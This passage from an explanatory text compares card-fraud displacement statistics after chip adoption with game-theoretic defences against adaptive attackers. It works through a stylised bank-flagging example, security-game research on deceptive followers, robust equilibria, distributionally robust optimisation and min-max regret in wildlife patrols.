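Chip cards made counterfeiting much harder but left other kinds of fraud open, so the loss figures give some idea of how much fraudsters switch between them. Counterfeiters copy the data on a card's magnetic stripe, which is the same for every payment. A chip generates a new code each time, so a copied stripe doesn't work where a shop reads the chip, but an online thief needs only the card details.

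Britain introduced chip cards with PINs in 2004. Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005) reports figures from APACS, the British payments association, for the first halves of 2004 and 2005. Fraud losses on remote purchases (internet, phone and mail order) rose from £70.2 million to £90.6 million, while total card fraud fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. All other card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million, and the £20.4 million rise in remote fraud offset about 38% of that drop.

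APACS attributed the rise to fraudsters moving online, but some of it would probably have happened anyway. According to Electronic Payments International, British losses on remote purchases rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008 while the value of online shopping rose by 524%.

Fraud also moved abroad. Counterfeit losses on British cards were £129.7 million in 2004, according to Pinsent Masons' *Card fraud in 2004 cost £504 million in UK*. They rose to £169.8 million in 2008, mostly because criminals used copied cards in countries that had no chip terminals yet. Criminals lost that option too as more countries installed the terminals. By 2025 counterfeit losses were £4.7 million, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026).

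In the United States, fraud prevented in shops seems at first glance to have been fully displaced to remote payments after October 2015, when shops without chip terminals became liable for counterfeit fraud. The Federal Reserve Board's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) reports that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion. The share of card spending lost to fraud hardly changed, at about 13.5 basis points (hundredths of a percent).

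Longer series for debit cards make this look less like a mass move to remote fraud. Hayashi (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, found in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that the remote fraud rate on networks such as Visa and Mastercard rose by more than 2 basis points in the two years before the change and by less than 2 in the two years after it, whereas many other countries saw a jump. She suggests that American fraudsters had less reason to move and that American firms already had fairly good online defences.

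The old method still worked, because criminals could damage a copied card's chip on purpose so that the terminal read the stripe instead. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports a counterfeit rate on the same networks of 9.0 basis points in 2015 and 9.1 in 2021, against about 0.1 in Australia and France. The rate was 8.0 in 2023, according to newer figures from the Kansas City Fed. This fits the payments example, in which thieves have no reason to switch to bursts while large transfers are still profitable.

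Other countries have closed the routes for fraud one at a time. King (2019), in *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment*, reports that Australian shops had a reason to accept chips from 2013 or 2014, depending on the card network, while cash machines had until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud continued at the machines and fell sharply only in 2017. France added stronger identity checks for online purchases, and remote and total card fraud both fell in 2016 and 2017. But cheque fraud rose by 9% in 2017, to €296 million, so some of the fraud may have moved again, this time to cheques.

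Attackers can also change how they use a method. UK Finance counted 1.4 million cases of remote purchase fraud in 2016 and 3.2 million in 2025, but the average loss fell from £300 to £132, so the total was a little above £420 million in both years. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes with lowering the loss per case, although criminals now trick customers into revealing the codes. Losses from scams in which victims make the payment themselves rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million, while losses from payments customers had not authorised fell by 5%. Some of the scams counted in 2025 started years earlier, because victims of investment and romance fraud often take a long time to notice.

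These statistics count money rather than people, so they can't show whether counterfeiters moved online or gave up while other people started committing fraud there. They do rule out a fixed mix of attackers, but they also fit badly with free switching, since British card fraud fell from 8.4p to 5.7p per £100 spent between 2016 and 2025. A bank that wants to know whether more than a third of its thieves could switch would have to investigate, for example by checking whether the same accounts or devices turn up in both kinds of fraud.

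### Attackers who pretend to be another type

Attackers who can't change type may still be able to imitate another type. In the payments example, thieves lose nothing by doing this when $a=0.8$, because they then earn as much from an ordinary payment as from a large transfer. If all 90 send only ordinary payments for a few weeks, the bank will record no large-transfer fraud. If it concluded that the thieves had gone, it would stop flagging A, and they would take 100 each. A bank is harder to fool if it works out which type would send ordinary payments.

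Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, studied this problem for a leader who learns a follower's type from its responses and then plays the best strategy against that type. In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas at a time. Black-market prices determine whether a poacher is type A or type B, with equal probability. Against type A, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher 0 and the ranger 0.5. Against type B, the ranger should divide the time equally, which gives both 0.

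If a type-A poacher always responds as type B would, it gets the equal split and earns 1 instead of 0. The ranger's result against it falls from 0.5 to 0. The poacher continues to imitate type B afterwards, so the ranger never finds out.

In some games, a leader that ignores such lies has an unlimited loss relative to what it could have earned. In others, the lie helps both sides. For example, in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to prefer cooperation makes it safe for the leader to cooperate, and both do better than if they had defected.

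As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose that the leader announce in advance a menu of strategies, one for each type it might identify, chosen so that attackers gain nothing by lying. The ranger can keep both patrol plans but, against a poacher who acts like type B, patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type-B poacher then prefers area 2, so a type-A poacher imitating one must also attack area 2, and does better by being honest. The ranger's average result is just under 0.25, compared with 0 for the best single plan against both types, which is the Bayesian Stackelberg rule.

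The best menu that gives no type a reason to lie is never worse for the leader than the Bayesian rule, because the leader could put that rule in every entry. But with many types, even finding a menu within a useful factor of the best is NP-hard. If the leader also randomises over the entries for each type, a linear program finds the best menu under which no type gains by lying.

In randomly generated games, the menus did much better than the Bayesian rule and came close to what the leader would earn from honest followers. A leader who believed every follower usually came close too, because harmful and helpful lies tended to cancel out. Such a leader did worse as the number of types grew.

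An attacker's lies are more likely to hurt the defender when the two have opposed interests. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, by Gan, Guo and colleagues, studies games in which a defender spreads guards over targets. In one example, a single guard protects two targets, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from one target and 1 from the other. If the attacker is honest, the attacker gets 0.75 and the defender gets −0.25. If the attacker pretends to value both targets at 1, the defender splits the guard's time equally, and the attacker gets 1.5 while the defender gets −0.5.

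Gan and colleagues proved that an attacker who can imitate any type always has an optimal lie that makes the game look zero-sum. This lie leads the defender to play its maximin strategy, the one with the best worst case over the targets. The defender could have computed that strategy without learning anything about the attacker. Methods that gather no information can't be manipulated this way, but they give weaker strategies when the attacker would have been honest.

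The defender can respond with a menu here too. No menu can beat the maximin result against an attacker whose true interests are the opposite of the defender's, so the worst-case result is a poor way to compare menus. Gan and colleagues instead divide the defender's result against each type by the result if the attacker were honest, and maximise the lowest of these ratios. A fast algorithm finds the best menu for any finite list of types in this kind of game.

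On random lists of types, the menu was only marginally better than ignoring deception. When the list always included the type that makes the game zero-sum, a defender who ignored deception lost a lot, and the best menu often recovered almost all of that loss. A simpler method, which assumes the attacker responds partly at random, did better than ignoring deception but worse than the best menu, and it doesn't need a list of types. The loss from ignoring deception therefore depends heavily on which types attackers can plausibly imitate.

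Both of these models have one attacker who lies consistently. Fraud records mix many attackers, and perhaps only some of them lie. In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha consider a defender who uses past attacks to estimate how reliably attackers choose the targets with the highest payoffs. Most attackers behave as a single number describes, but one clever attacker adds attacks to distort the defender's estimate of it. Butler and colleagues showed that the true values that could have led to the distorted estimate form an interval, and gave a search method for finding its ends. The defender then chooses the strategy with the best worst case over that interval.

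In simulations with 50 honest attacks recorded under each of five defender strategies, the defender's result fell steeply as the share of false attacks rose without the correction, and much more slowly with it. The correction requires the defender to know the ratio of false attacks to honest ones. It also assumes that the clever attacker expects the defender to believe the data, so an attacker who anticipated the correction could choose its false attacks differently.

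## Which attackers should the guarantee cover?

The min-max rule's limit of 4,000 a day applies only to thieves and burst attackers. Computing a min-max rule requires first choosing the uncertainty set, which is the set of attackers that the guarantee covers.

Suppose the bank hears of insiders who can steal 500 through what looks like an ordinary payment. If it leaves them off the list and all 100 attackers are insiders, the day costs 52,000. If it adds them, the min-max rule flags 80% of ordinary payments and no large transfers or bursts, because reducing any attacker's average take below 100 would cost more in false alarms than it saved. A day with 100 attackers then costs 47,600. If insiders could take only 400, flagging ordinary payments would cost more than it saved. No other flagging would improve the worst case, so the bank would flag nothing.

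Insiders may well exist, but a day on which all 100 attackers are insiders is implausible. If one of the 100 is an insider, the old rule costs 480 more than before, and the new rule costs 43,600 more. The bank could instead cap the number of insiders it plans for, which replaces the set of types with a set of priors.

### An uncertain number of attacks

The bank may also be unsure how many attacks to expect. Each extra attack adds to the cost, so the worst case is always the largest number the guarantee covers. The table shows the min-max rule for different upper limits on the number of attacks, and what each rule costs when thieves are the only attackers.

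| Attacks per day covered | Rule | 20 thieves | 100 thieves | 1,000 thieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fewer than 10 | flag nothing | 2,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| up to between 10 and 50 | $a=0.5,\ b=0$ | 1,500 | 5,500 | 50,500 |
| up to between 50 and 2,400 | $a=0.8,\ b=0.6$ | 2,400 | 4,000 | 22,000 |
| more than 2,400 | flag everything | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |

Guarding B saves more than it costs only above 40 burst attackers a day. The threshold in the table is 50 because holding everyone below 50 also means flagging more of A. A bank that plans for 30 attacks and gets 100 pays 1,500 more than necessary. To guarantee against any number of attacks, a bank has to flag every payment, since any other rule lets the cost grow without limit. Otherwise it doesn't need a good estimate of the number of attacks, because any upper limit from 50 to 2,400 leads to the same rule.

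*A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon, 2006) assumes that intruders partly control the base rate. The evaluator estimates the base rate, puts an interval around the estimate, and assumes that intruders pick the worst value in the interval. The evaluator also allows for some missed attacks and unexpected false alarms, and finds the best detector setting by solving a zero-sum game. If the interval is wide enough, the solution is the setting at which an attack and a normal event have the same expected loss, so the base rate no longer affects the expected loss. Otherwise the worst base rate is one end of the interval, usually the upper one.

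One of their examples uses the widest possible interval. In some wireless networks, devices pass on each other's data, and a "watchdog" device listens to check that its neighbour does so. The watchdog misses a quarter of dropped packets and wrongly reports half of forwarded ones. Selfish neighbours choose how often to drop packets so that the watchdog looks unreliable during a trial. The watchdog's best reply is to follow its observations four times in five and otherwise report nothing. It then misses 40% of dropped packets and wrongly reports 40% of forwarded ones, so its error rate is 40% however often the neighbours drop packets.

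That is a poor result if the neighbours are mostly honest. If they dropped one packet in a hundred, a watchdog that never reported anything would be wrong only 1% of the time.

Cárdenas and colleagues also tested narrower allowances. They built a simple detector for buffer overflows, attacks that feed a program more data than it has room for, and tuned it on 81,108 program runs that included 13 attacks. A missed attack cost 850 and a false alarm 100. The tuned setting should have cost 2,830 per 100,000 runs, but it cost 6,934 on three other weeks of data. They then chose a setting that allowed for one attack in ten going undetected and for some extra false alarms. Its cost was guaranteed to be at most 5,190 and was actually 2,730.

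The interval around the base rate contributed nothing to this improvement. Its upper end was the original estimate, about 16 attacks per 100,000 runs, so its worst case was the rate they had used before. The actual rate in the other three weeks was about 7, below the interval. Overestimating the rate did no harm because fewer attacks cause less loss. Cárdenas and colleagues warn, though, that an evaluator who is too pessimistic can end up with a worse setting than necessary.

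### When the attacker who gains most does the least harm

If the bank loses what attackers gain, uncertainty about their gains is easy to handle, because the worst case is the top of each range. For example, if an ordinary payment might bring an attacker between 20 and 30, the bank plans for 30, which gives $a=0.7$, $b=0.4$ and a guarantee of 4,500. The bank flags less than before because attackers it drives away from A and B can take more from C. Attackers who make mistakes cost the bank less.

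Neither of these shortcuts works when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. The thieves in the resale example keep 30 of the 100 they take with a large transfer and 18 of the 20 they take with an ordinary payment, while burst attackers keep everything they take. With no flagging, a burst attacker gains 50 and a thief gains 30, but the thief costs the bank 100, twice as much as the burst attacker.

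If a bank put attackers' gains into the min-max program, it would limit every type's gain to 20. It could instead limit its own loss to 20 per attacker.

| What the bank limits to 20 | $a$ | $b$ | A thief's best option | Cost if all are thieves | Cost if all are burst attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each attacker's gain | 0.33 | 0.6 | large transfer | 8,200 | 3,533 |
| Its own loss per attacker | just above 0.4 | 0.6 | ordinary payment | 3,600 | 3,600 |

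The rules look almost the same, but under the first a thief still earns more from a large transfer (20) than from an ordinary payment (18). Each large transfer that gets through costs the bank 100.

*Monotonic Maximin*, by Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, gives an example with one guard, three targets and payoffs that are not zero-sum. If the guard covers the targets 15%, 64% and 21% of the time, the attacker's expected gain is 1.05 whichever target it picks, and no other coverage keeps its best expected gain lower. The defender then expects to gain 3.5 if the attacker picks the second target and to lose about 7.5 if it picks either of the others. If the guard instead covers them 33%, 20% and 47% of the time, the defender's expected loss is at most 4.38, but the attacker can expect to gain about 7.2 from the second target.

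With payoffs like these, the defender's result depends on how the attacker chooses among options that are almost equally good for it. Researchers studying security games, in which a defender spreads limited guards over targets and the attacker picks one, have therefore defined sets of attackers based on stronger or weaker assumptions about that choice.

### From exact payoffs to an attacker who may do anything

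The resale example shows why a defender might want such a set. With the share of burst attackers still at $q=0.1$, the bank leaves B alone and only has to deal with 90 thieves. If it knows exactly how much thieves keep from a large transfer, it sets $a$ just above 0.4 and pays 2,700 a day. But if they actually keep 31 instead of 30, they continue sending large transfers and the bank pays 6,300 a day.

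Kiekintveld, Islam and Kreinovich (2013), in *Security Games with Interval Uncertainty*, replace each of the attacker's payoffs with an interval. For any defence, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Find the lowest and highest expected payoff the attacker could have from each target.
2. Take the largest of the lowest payoffs and call it $R$. The attacker can always get at least this much.
3. List every target whose highest payoff is at least $R$. Each of these could be the best target for some attacker within the intervals.
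4. Find the defender's worst result over the listed targets.

The defender picks the defence whose worst result is best. Suppose thieves keep between 24 and 36 of a large transfer. At $a=0.4$, a large transfer is worth between 14.4 and 21.6 to a thief, and an ordinary payment is worth 18. So $R$ is 18, large transfers are on the list, and the bank has to plan for a loss of 60 per thief. Once $a$ passes 0.5, a large transfer is worth less than 18 even to a thief who keeps 36, so it drops off the list. The day then costs 2,800, which means that covering the whole interval costs the bank an extra 100 a day.

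The method is also fast. It searches over possible values of the defender's guaranteed result and checks at each step whether there are enough guards to achieve it. In tests by Kiekintveld and colleagues, it solved games with 10,000 targets in half the time that an exact integer program needed for games with 300.

Other sets make no assumption about where the defender's error comes from. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) allows the follower to choose any response whose payoff is within $\delta$ of the best one, and assumes it picks the one worst for the leader. The follower might have misjudged the leader's strategy, or the leader might have misjudged the follower's payoffs.

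If thieves may settle for up to 3 less than their best option, the bank needs $30(1-a)\le 18-3$, so $a$ must be at least 0.5, the same minimum as for the interval from 24 to 36. If they may settle for up to $\delta$ less, the minimum is $a=0.4+\delta/30$. At $\delta=12$ this reaches 0.8, where a large transfer costs the bank no more than an ordinary payment does, so the bank has no reason to raise $a$ further.

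Gan and colleagues prove that the leader's guarantee always behaves in this way. As $\delta$ grows, it falls from the result against a perfectly rational follower to the maximin result, which holds against a follower who may do anything. For small $\delta$ the fall is gradual. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the leader can make any response it chooses the follower's best by a margin of $\Delta$, then the leader loses at most $\delta/\Delta$. It can do this by mixing two strategies: the one that is best against a rational follower, and, with weight $\delta/\Delta$, one that makes the desired response better by $\Delta$. The desired response is then better by at least $\delta$, so a nearly rational follower still chooses it. For the bank, flagging every large transfer makes an ordinary payment better for the attacker by 18. With $\delta=3$ the weight is one sixth, and mixing $a=0.4$ with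 $a=1$ in that proportion gives 0.5 again.

The two extreme strategies can both fall well short of the best one. Gan and colleagues construct a game in which, at an intermediate $\delta$, each does worse than the best strategy by at least a quarter of the payoff scale. Computing the best strategy is harder than in the interval model, and for general games even approximating it closely is NP-hard.

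A fixed $\delta$ also creates a sudden jump in losses. A bank that sets $a=0.5$ for $\delta=3$ loses 2,800 if thieves settle for up to 3 less, but 5,500 if they settle for 4 less. Pita, John and colleagues raise this objection in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* and propose a gradual limit. When an attacker departs from its best option, the defender's extra loss may be at most $\beta$ times what the attacker gives up. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the maximin guarantee, and a very large $\beta$ gives the rule for a perfectly rational attacker. With $\beta=1$, the bank would choose $a\approx0.71$. A thief who sent a large transfer anyway would give up about 9.2, and the bank would lose about 9.2 more than if he had sent an ordinary payment.

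All of these methods require someone to choose a number. Jiang and colleagues avoid this by assuming only that the attacker is monotone, meaning that it attacks a better target at least as often as a worse one. This covers regular quantal response, a family of models from behavioural economics in which people choose better options more often but not always. Against any given defence, the worst monotone attacker spreads its attacks equally over its best $K$ targets for some $K$, so the defender only has to check as many cases as there are targets.

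With two options, the worst monotone thieves either all send the better one or split evenly. At $a=0.5$, the bank loses an average of 35 per thief to an even split, and it does best to raise $a$ to 0.8. Monotonicity is only one of the four conditions that define regular quantal response. Jiang and colleagues showed that narrowing the set of attackers by adding the other three wouldn't improve the guarantee, because for any given defence some model that meets all four comes arbitrarily close to the worst monotone attacker.

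The last set contains an attacker who may do anything, including things that hurt itself. The table gives the bank's worst daily cost at $q=0.1$ for each set and three levels of flagging. (The first two levels are just above the numbers shown.)

| What the 90 thieves may do | $a=0.4$ | $a=0.5$ | $a=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose their best option, keeping 30 of a large transfer | 2,700 | 2,800 | 3,100 |
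| Choose their best option, keeping 24 to 36 | 6,300 | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Choose anything within 3 of their best option | 6,300 | 2,800 | 3,100 |
| Choose the better option at least as often | 4,500 | 4,150 | 3,100 |
| Choose anything | 6,300 | 5,500 | 3,100 |

The rows run roughly from least to most conservative, but the sets don't all nest. A nearly rational thief can send all his payments as large transfers when they are slightly worse for him, but a monotone thief can't. A monotone thief can send half his payments as large transfers even when they are much worse for him, which near rationality rules out.

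Here the largest set is cheap to cover. Setting $a=0.8$ instead of $a=0.5$ costs 300 a day more if thieves are nearly rational, but saves 2,400 a day if they are unrestricted and do their worst. The extra flagging is worthwhile if thieves do their worst on more than one day in nine. Covering insiders cost more than 40,000 a day. A defender can therefore compute the guarantee for several increasingly large sets and look for the point where the cost jumps.

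The choice among these sets of attackers matters less the closer a game is to zero-sum. Jiang and colleagues proved that in a zero-sum game the best rule against monotone attackers is also the best against arbitrary attackers, because a perfectly rational attacker already does the defender the most harm. In random games with six targets, three guards and unrelated payoffs, the rule for monotone attackers gave the defender an average of 0.37 against the worst monotone attacker, compared with −0.03 for maximin. The difference shrank as the payoffs became more opposed.

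### Several doubts at once

A bank that guards against each of its doubts separately may still be unprotected if two of them prove true together. Suppose thieves may keep up to 36 of a large transfer and may also settle for 3 less than their best option. Guarding against either possibility alone requires $a=0.5$, but guarding against both requires $36(1-a)\le 15$, or $a\approx0.58$. With $a=0.5$, the bank could pay 5,500 a day if both were true, while with $a\approx0.58$ it would pay about 2,880.

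Nguyen, Jiang and Tambe (2014), in *Stop the Compartmentalization*, built a method that handles several kinds of uncertainty at once: errors in the attacker's payoffs, attackers who are only monotone, guards who don't carry out the plan exactly, and attackers who misjudge how well each target is guarded. The defender maximises its result against the worst execution of its plan and the worst attacker behaviour consistent with the other uncertainties. They proved that this reduces to an ordinary worst-case problem that widens the range of attacker payoffs at each target to include all the errors and counts only the least protection the guards might provide.

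Nguyen and colleagues tested the combined method on 500 random games with six targets, in which each side gained 1 to 10 from a success and lost 1 to 10 from a failure. The attackers were monotone, and the errors were small, at most 0.1 in the attacker's payoffs and 0.01 each in execution and observation. The defender's average worst-case result was 0.19 with the combined method, −0.06 with the interval method alone, and −0.26 with a method for execution and observation errors, even though they had tuned the parameters of the other two methods to do as well as possible in the test.

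The rule that covers only monotone attackers did worst, at −0.97. It allows for a very large set of behaviours but treats the payoffs and the guards' coverage as exact. It probably did badly because its best defence makes several targets equally attractive, so a small error is enough to break the tie against the defender. A set can therefore include too many behaviours while allowing for too little error in payoffs and coverage.

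The combined method takes 85 seconds for nine targets when it covers everything. A faster version, which assumes that attackers always choose their best option, handles the remaining errors in 0.05 seconds for 320 targets. With 80 targets and errors five times as large as before, its average worst-case result was −2.06, compared with about −2.8 for the methods that cover only one kind of error.

The defender still has to choose how wide to make the intervals. If they are too wide, the defender is back at maximin, as happened to the interval method when Nguyen and colleagues set its payoff errors to 5. Kiekintveld and colleagues derived the width from a probability distribution over the attacker's payoffs, by taking the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The best multiple varied between games and was generally smaller in small games and when the payoffs were more uncertain.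 They found no obvious way to set it in advance, so they tried eight values from 0.6 to 2 and kept the one that did best against attackers drawn from the distribution. A defender without such a distribution can't tune the width this way and has to judge which payoffs are plausible.

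## Can a defence use a prior and still limit the worst case?

A bank that believes one attacker in ten is a burst attacker can pay 3,100 a day in expectation and risk 5,800, or it can pay 4,000 whoever turns up. Many rules lie between these two. The useful ones all flag large transfers with probability $a=0.8$ and differ only in how often they flag bursts. For any $b$ from 0 to 0.6, the costs are

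$$L_{\text{thief}}=2800+2000b,\qquad L_{\text{burst}}=5800-3000b,\qquad \text{expected cost at } q=0.1:\ 3100+1500b.$$

Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have proposed several methods for choosing such a rule, and these methods lead the bank to quite different values of $b$.

### A cap on the worst case

One proposal keeps the prior and adds a limit. Hodges and Lehmann (1952), in *The use of Previous Experience in Reaching Statistical Decisions*, suggested considering only rules whose worst case exceeds the min-max cost by no more than a chosen amount. Among those rules, the statistician picks the one with the lowest expected cost under a prior guessed from past experience. The result is a restricted Bayes rule:

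$$\min_\pi \sum_i p_i\,L_i(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \max_i L_i(\pi)\le C.$$

Suppose the bank accepts a worst case of 5,000, which is 1,000 above the min-max cost. It then needs $5800-3000b\le 5000$, and the smallest $b$ that satisfies this is $4/15$, or about 0.27. The expected cost is 3,500, compared with 3,100 under the Bayesian rule and 4,000 under the min-max rule. The bank raises 267 false alarms a day, compared with 160 and 400 under those two rules. The cap holds however the mix of attackers changes, so the day would cost 5,000 if every thief learned to send bursts.

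The calculation is no harder than the Bayesian one. The defender solves the Bayesian linear program with one added constraint per attacker type, which limits the combined loss from that type's gains and from false alarms to $C$.

Each unit off the worst case costs the bank half a unit of expected cost, because raising $b$ by 0.01 lowers the cost of a day of burst attackers by 30 and raises the expected cost by 15. (The bank could also lower the cost of such a day by flagging fewer large transfers, but thieves would then take more, and each unit saved would cost eight.)

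Each unit taken off the worst case adds half a unit to the expected cost all the way from 5,800 to 4,000, so a bank that weighed only these two quantities would have no reason to stop in between. If it would accept an increase of more than half a unit, it would choose the min-max rule, and otherwise it would keep the Bayesian one. A cap of 5,000 makes sense only if losses above 5,000 have some further consequence, such as exhausting the bank's daily reserve for fraud. In problems with many kinds of cases, the expected cost usually rises faster as the cap tightens, and the first reductions in the worst case can add little to it.

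### A range of priors

The bank may have no particular limit in mind but doubt its estimate of $q$. It can then replace the single prior with a set of priors, usually written $\Gamma$, and minimise the expected cost under the worst member:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{p\in\Gamma}\ \sum_i p_i\,L_i(\pi).$$

Statisticians call this gamma-minimax, and Herbert Robbins and I. J. Good discussed it in the early 1950s. In operations research it is called distributionally robust optimisation. The solution is the Bayesian defence if $\Gamma$ contains one prior, and the min-max defence if it contains every prior.

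A simple way to build the set is to include every prior within a total variation distance $\delta$ of the estimate. The worst member then moves $\delta$ of probability from the cheapest type to the most expensive one (as long as the cheapest type has that much to give up). With two types, the defender therefore minimises

$$\text{expected cost under the estimate}\;+\;\delta\times\big[\text{highest cost over the types}-\text{lowest cost}\big].$$

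For the bank, the worst-case expected cost is $3100+1500b+\delta(3000-5000b)$. This is lowest at $b=0$ if $\delta$ is below 0.3 and at $b=0.6$ if $\delta$ is above 0.3. The choice changes at 0.3 because the upper end of the range for $q$ is then 0.4, the share above which guarding B lowers the expected cost. A bank that puts $q$ between 0 and 0.3 keeps its Bayesian rule, and its expected cost is at most 3,700 if $q$ is in that range. A bank that puts $q$ between 0 and 0.5 should use the min-max rule.

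So the range gives the bank no intermediate rule, partly because the example has so few kinds of payment. When legitimate payments are spread over many amounts, as in the card data, the best limits change gradually with the prior, and the rule would too.

A defender can also use the set of all distributions with a given average. Ananthanarayanan and Kroer (2022), in *Computing the optimal distributionally-robust strategy to commit to*, find this choice curious because it treats the average as exactly known and everything else about the distribution as unknown. They prefer a set built with the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves.

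The difference matters when the defender worries about attackers who are not on its list. Under total variation, a radius of 0.05 allows five of the day's 100 attackers to be insiders who each take 500 from an ordinary payment, or five who each take 5,000. Under the simplest Wasserstein distance, which measures the gap between two attackers as the largest difference in their gains, a thief and an insider who takes 500 are 480 apart. A radius of 5 per attacker, or 500 over the day, therefore allows one such insider, or lets every attacker gain 5 more than expected.

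Either surprise costs the bank 500 more under any rule that never flags ordinary payments. Because the added cost is the same for all these rules, the Bayesian rule remains the best choice unless the radius reaches several hundred. A bank could therefore double or triple such a radius without changing its rule, while a total variation radius of 0.31 would make it switch directly to the min-max rule.

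Ananthanarayanan and Kroer applied these sets to Stackelberg games with arbitrary payoffs. They proved that a best commitment always exists for a wide class of sets, provided the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. Their result also settled an open question about purely worst-case commitments in games with several stages.

Finding the best commitment is slow for the same reason as in the Bayesian case. When the set contains infinitely many attackers, the algorithm starts with the few attackers in the estimate and solves a mixed-integer program. It then looks for the attacker whose constraint the solution violates most, adds that attacker and solves again.

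Ananthanarayanan and Kroer timed this on an inspection game in which an inspector and a cheater each pick some of seven sites, and the inspector loses if their choices don't overlap. Running time grew exponentially with the number of attackers in the estimate and hardly changed with the radius. These tests measured only speed, so they don't show how much the extra robustness would help a defender.

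### The smallest possible regret

A min-max rule can be dominated by a type against which the bank can do little anyway. Regret removes that part of the cost. For each type, the defender works out the lowest cost it could have achieved had it known the type, and it then minimises the largest excess over that figure:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ \Big[L_i(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}L_i(\pi')\Big].$$

The usual source for this criterion is a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage. In the payments example, a bank would pay 2,800 if it knew all its attackers were thieves, and 3,200 if it knew they were all burst attackers. With $a=0.8$, the regrets are $2000b$ against thieves and $2600-3000b$ against burst attackers. Both equal 1,040 at $b=0.52$.

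| Rule | Regret if all are thieves | Regret if all are burst attackers | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian for $q=0.1$ ($b=0$) | 0 | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| Min-max regret ($b=0.52$) | 1,040 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Min-max ($b=0.6$) | 1,200 | 800 | 1,200 |

The min-max regret rule costs 3,840 against thieves and 4,240 against burst attackers. At $q=0.1$ the bank expects to pay 3,880 under this rule, only 120 less than under the min-max rule. The regret limit of 1,040 also holds for every mix of the two types, since regret is largest when all attackers are of one type.

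The gap between the criteria is much wider when the list includes a type the bank can barely defend against. Adding insiders who can steal 500 through ordinary payments made the min-max bank flag 80% of all ordinary payments, and that rule costs 47,100 a day at $q=0.1$ with no insiders present. Regret counts only the avoidable loss. A day of 100 insiders costs 47,000 under the best rule and 50,000 if the bank flags nothing, so only 3,000 is avoidable. The min-max regret rule flags no ordinary payments, with $a=0.42$ and $b=0$, and costs 6,140 at $q=0.1$. That is still twice what the Bayesian bank pays, because the rule flags fewer large transfers to limit false alarms that would be wasted on a day of insiders.

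The bank can also use regret with a vague prior. If it is sure only that $q$ is at most 0.8, the range-of-priors criterion gives $b=0.6$. Minimising the largest regret over the same range gives $b=0.3$, an intermediate rule with a regret of at most 600, and the bank doesn't have to name a cap.

A well-known defect of Savage's criterion is that an option nobody would choose can change the choice among the others. Suppose a supplier offers the bank a filter to replace its own rules, which would cost 1,800 on a day of thieves and 20,000 on a day of burst attackers. At $q=0.1$ its expected cost is 3,620, so the Bayesian bank would refuse it. Banks using the other criteria in this section, including min-max regret, would refuse it too. But the offer lowers the best achievable cost against thieves from 2,800 to 1,800, which raises every regret against thieves by 1,000, so the regrets now balance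 at $b=0.32$.

| Rule | Largest regret before the offer | Largest regret after the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $b=0.32$ | 1,640 | 1,640 |
| $b=0.52$ | 1,040 | 2,040 |

The bank now prefers $b=0.32$ to $b=0.52$, although it doesn't buy the filter and has learned nothing about its attackers. One can reply that the bank would have missed a better chance against thieves, but a fraud team would have trouble explaining to an auditor why a rejected sales offer made it relax its checks on bursts.

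### Regret in wildlife patrols

In security games, researchers have used min-max regret to plan patrols against poachers when rangers know the animals and terrain only roughly. This is difficult because regret is measured against the best patrol, which differs for each possible set of payoffs. With two types, the bank can solve two small problems in advance, but if payoffs can lie anywhere in an interval, there are infinitely many problems to solve.

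*Making the most of Our Regrets*, by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, presents ARROW, an algorithm for finding the patrol whose largest regret is as small as possible. ARROW starts with a few payoff tables drawn at random and finds the best patrol for those. It then searches for the table that gives that patrol the highest regret, adds it to the list and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search is only local, so it can miss the worst table, although in tests 40 rounds largely made up for this.

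Nguyen and colleagues illustrate min-max regret with one ranger and two places. At the first place, a poacher gains 2 to 3 if successful and loses 0 to 2 if caught. At the second, the poacher gains 5 to 7 or loses 9 to 10. The game is zero-sum, and the poacher favours better places without always choosing the best. The min-max regret patrol spends 35% of its time at the first place and 65% at the second. In the worst case for this patrol, the ranger gets −0.14, but would have got 2.06 with the best patrol for those payoffs, which divides the time 48% to 52%. The largest regret is therefore 2.20.

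The model of the poacher came from a year of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, with 2,352 attacks spread over 2,423 cells of one square kilometre. A model in which poachers always choose the best target predicted the attacks extremely badly. The most accurate model scored each cell by its patrols, its animals, the penalty and the distance from the park's entry points. It ranks a randomly chosen attacked cell above a randomly chosen unattacked one 73% of the time.

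On ten random subsets of 50 cells, ARROW's patrols had a much lower maximum regret than the rangers' actual patrols. However, the comparison favours ARROW, because maximum regret is the quantity ARROW minimises. It doesn't show how many animals ARROW's patrols would have saved.

The size of the regret also shows how much better information could be worth. Nguyen and colleagues used it to choose flight paths for drones that survey animals. In simulations, flying over the cells that contributed most to the regret reduced the regret far more than flying at random. By the same reasoning, the bank could save at most 1,040 a day by learning which type it faces.

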